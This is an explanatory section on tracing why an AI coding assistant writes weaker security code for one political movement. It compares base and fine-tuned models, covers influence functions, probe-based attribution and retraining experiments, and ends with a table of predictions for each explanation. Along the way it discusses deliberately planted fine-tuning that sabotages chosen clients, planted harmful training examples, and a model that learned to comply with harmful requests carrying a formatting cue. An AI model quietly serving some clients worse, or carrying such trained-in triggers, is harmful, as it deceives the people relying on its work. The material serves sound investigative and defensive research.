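| Two bases with their fine-tuning data exchanged | Whether the gap follows the base or the fine-tuning data | Which feature of the base is responsible |

Some developers also mix instruction-style examples into the last part of pretraining and still call the result a base model, so a gap in a base model doesn't always come from ordinary web text.

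Comparing the model's internal activity before and after tuning could help the investigator find deliberate training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activity in ways that reveal the subject. If a developer had fine-tuned the assistant only on examples about the movement, the investigator might find such traces. A few examples mixed into ordinary post-training could be much harder to detect, because that training covers so many subjects.

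Swapping fine-tuning data between two models is more informative than comparing a base model with its tuned version. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge a treatment differently when a doctor quotes its survival rate instead of its death rate. They fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, using a scale from −1 to 1.

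On one measure of how far a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When each was fine-tuned on the other's data instead, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction. Anyone who compared only the base and tuned versions would have blamed the fine-tuning data.

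Itzhak and colleagues compared the tuned models on all 32 biases at once, grouping them once by base model and once by fine-tuning data, and measured how separate the groups were. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. The base model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but its score was still low because the groups overlapped a good deal.

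Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining has limits. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, and the exchange can't separate the effects of these differences. The researchers also trained only a limited set of added parameters and cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, so full post-training might have had more influence. Most of the biases don't concern groups of people. Scores also varied between random seeds, sometimes from near zero to much higher, so an investigator shouldn't rely on one tuned copy.

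Suppose that for the payment site, base A with its own data has an 8-point gap between the movement and the gardening club. Three possible results of the exchange would lead to different conclusions.

| Fine-tuned model | Gap follows the base | Gap follows the data | Gap needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A, data A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Base A, data B | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Base B, data A | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Base B, data B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

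The last column shows what we would expect if post-training selected a hostile character that only base A had learned. The experiment requires the original fine-tuning data, which most developers keep secret.

### Searching for the documents

If the base model has the gap, the next step is to look for the responsible documents. The main method of training data attribution, influence functions, estimates how a model's output would change if a document had been missing from its training. For a training document z and an output q, such as the unprotected password code, the influence is

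I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which changing the model's internal numbers would raise the loss on z fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the gradients change as those numbers change. At the end of ideal training, the pulls of all n documents cancel out. Removing z upsets this balance and moves the model's numbers by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n, which changes the loss on q by about I(z, q)/n. A positive score means that removing the document would make the output less likely.

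For example, suppose a model has only one parameter, its estimate of how hostile the next sentence will be, and it learns from ten documents, four hostile (scored 1) and six not (scored 0). With squared error as the loss, the best estimate is the average, 0.4. If we remove one hostile document, the formula predicts that the estimate will fall by 0.6/10 = 0.06. It actually falls by 0.067, to 3/9.

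The approximation is much less reliable in a large language model. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a true minimum, and H is far too large to compute, so researchers use simplified versions of it. The corpus is also too large to score in full, so *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used a sample of 5 million documents.

Hostility learned from many texts is harder to trace. If 10,000 articles insult the movement, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a tiny score even though together they are responsible. The scores also tend to follow surface features. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), two methods performed poorly on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the top matches for one of them shared many tokens with the output. That test searched only 400 documents,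 but the risk for the payment site is that the search would return other payment pages, whatever their authors thought of the movement.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against retraining. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences containing a certain grammatical feature or fact, and confirmed which abilities depended on those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions identified the removed sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the feature or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

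One of their refinements would suit the payment site. The investigator writes a secure version of the same program, q⁺, next to the insecure one, q⁻, and ranks documents by

I(z, q⁻) − I(z, q⁺)

This cancels much of what the two programs share, such as the subject of payments, and leaves documents that favour the insecure version.

Newer methods compare the model's internal activity instead of changes to its parameters. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe each example by the model's activity at the end of the prompt and by how that activity would have to change for the model to start the given answer. They then look for training examples whose descriptions resemble that of the bad output. In a fine-tuning set with planted harmful examples, 99.6% of the top 100 matches for a Llama 2 model were harmful, compared with 5.6% for influence functions. But the planted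 examples were distinct from the ordinary ones, which made them easier to find. The text that taught a model to neglect one client may look like ordinary news or code.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports tracing a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted back to training data. While training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the open model OLMo 2 had learned to comply with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the difference in internal activity between the harmful answers and the earlier refusals to get a single direction, called a probe. It then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched the probe. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%.

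More than a third of the behaviour remained, so either the ranking missed some of the cause or other data could also teach the behaviour. Two rival methods did better when the least data was removed. A pretraining document has no rejected version to subtract, so this method doesn't apply directly to a newspaper article about the movement.

### Why the investigator has to retrain

All these methods rank documents as possible causes. A document can rank high because it shares something else with the output. For example, hostile articles about the movement may come from the same old, badly built websites as the poor code. The only way to find out whether the articles or the code cause the gap is to change one, retrain the model and see whether the gap changes. Goodfire's 63% and the experiment that removed hostile tweets from GPT-2's training data are convincing because both results come from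 retraining.

Removing documents one at a time and retraining after each is impractical. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 individual passages from a training set of only 1,024. It trained one model on the full set and 50 with a single passage removed, then repeated this with 50 seeds to average out the randomness of training, for a total of 2,550 runs. For the payment site, the investigator should instead remove whole categories of text and start from a saved copy of the partly trained model where one exists. *Rewriting History* (2025) changed documents partway through pretraining and found that removing relevant ones suppressed what the model would have learned. Keyword matching worked better than neural search for choosing the documents, so a plain search for the movement's name is a reasonable start.

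It is better to replace text about the movement than to remove it all, because removal would also change how well the model knows the movement's name. In one version of the corpus, the investigator rewrites the hostile articles as neutral reports of the same length. In another, the investigator keeps the articles but replaces the poor code from the movement's websites with secure code. In a third, the investigator makes the same number of changes to unrelated documents, to show how much any edit affects the model's behaviour. Each version needs several training runs.

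If the gap disappears only when the hostile articles are changed, those articles caused it, at least in that model. If the gap remains after every edit, the suspected text wasn't necessary, though the model may have learned the same thing from related text that the search missed. Outsiders can run this test only on smaller open models. For a commercial assistant, only the developer has the corpus and the computing power, so the nearest substitute for outsiders is an experiment with an invented group.

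### What each explanation predicts

No single row of this table has to be the whole answer, since causes can combine.

| Origin of the gap | Controlled test | Changes to the prompt | Comparison of training stages | Changes to the data, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pretraining text | Worse code for the movement and other insulted groups | Normal code for the movement's opponents | Gap already in the base model, or follows the base when fine-tuning data is exchanged | Gap shrinks when neutral reports replace hostile articles |
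| Poor code in pretraining text | Worse code for any group with badly built websites, liked or not | Gap shrinks when the prompt includes a secure example | Gap already in the base model | Gap shrinks when better code replaces the poor code |
| Deliberate post-training | Worse code only for groups the developer chose | Gap depends on the cues used in training | No gap in the base model; gap follows the fine-tuning data | Gap disappears without the fine-tuning examples about those groups |
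| Unintended spread of post-training | Worse code or more refusals on sensitive subjects, including for the ministry | Worse code for the movement's opponents too, often with reasoning about policy | Little or no gap in the base model; may need a particular base and particular data together | Gap shrinks without the political fine-tuning examples, though they contain no code |
| Flaw in the test | Gap disappears with new tasks, matched prompts or a grader that can't see the client | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | No change beyond the variation between training runs |
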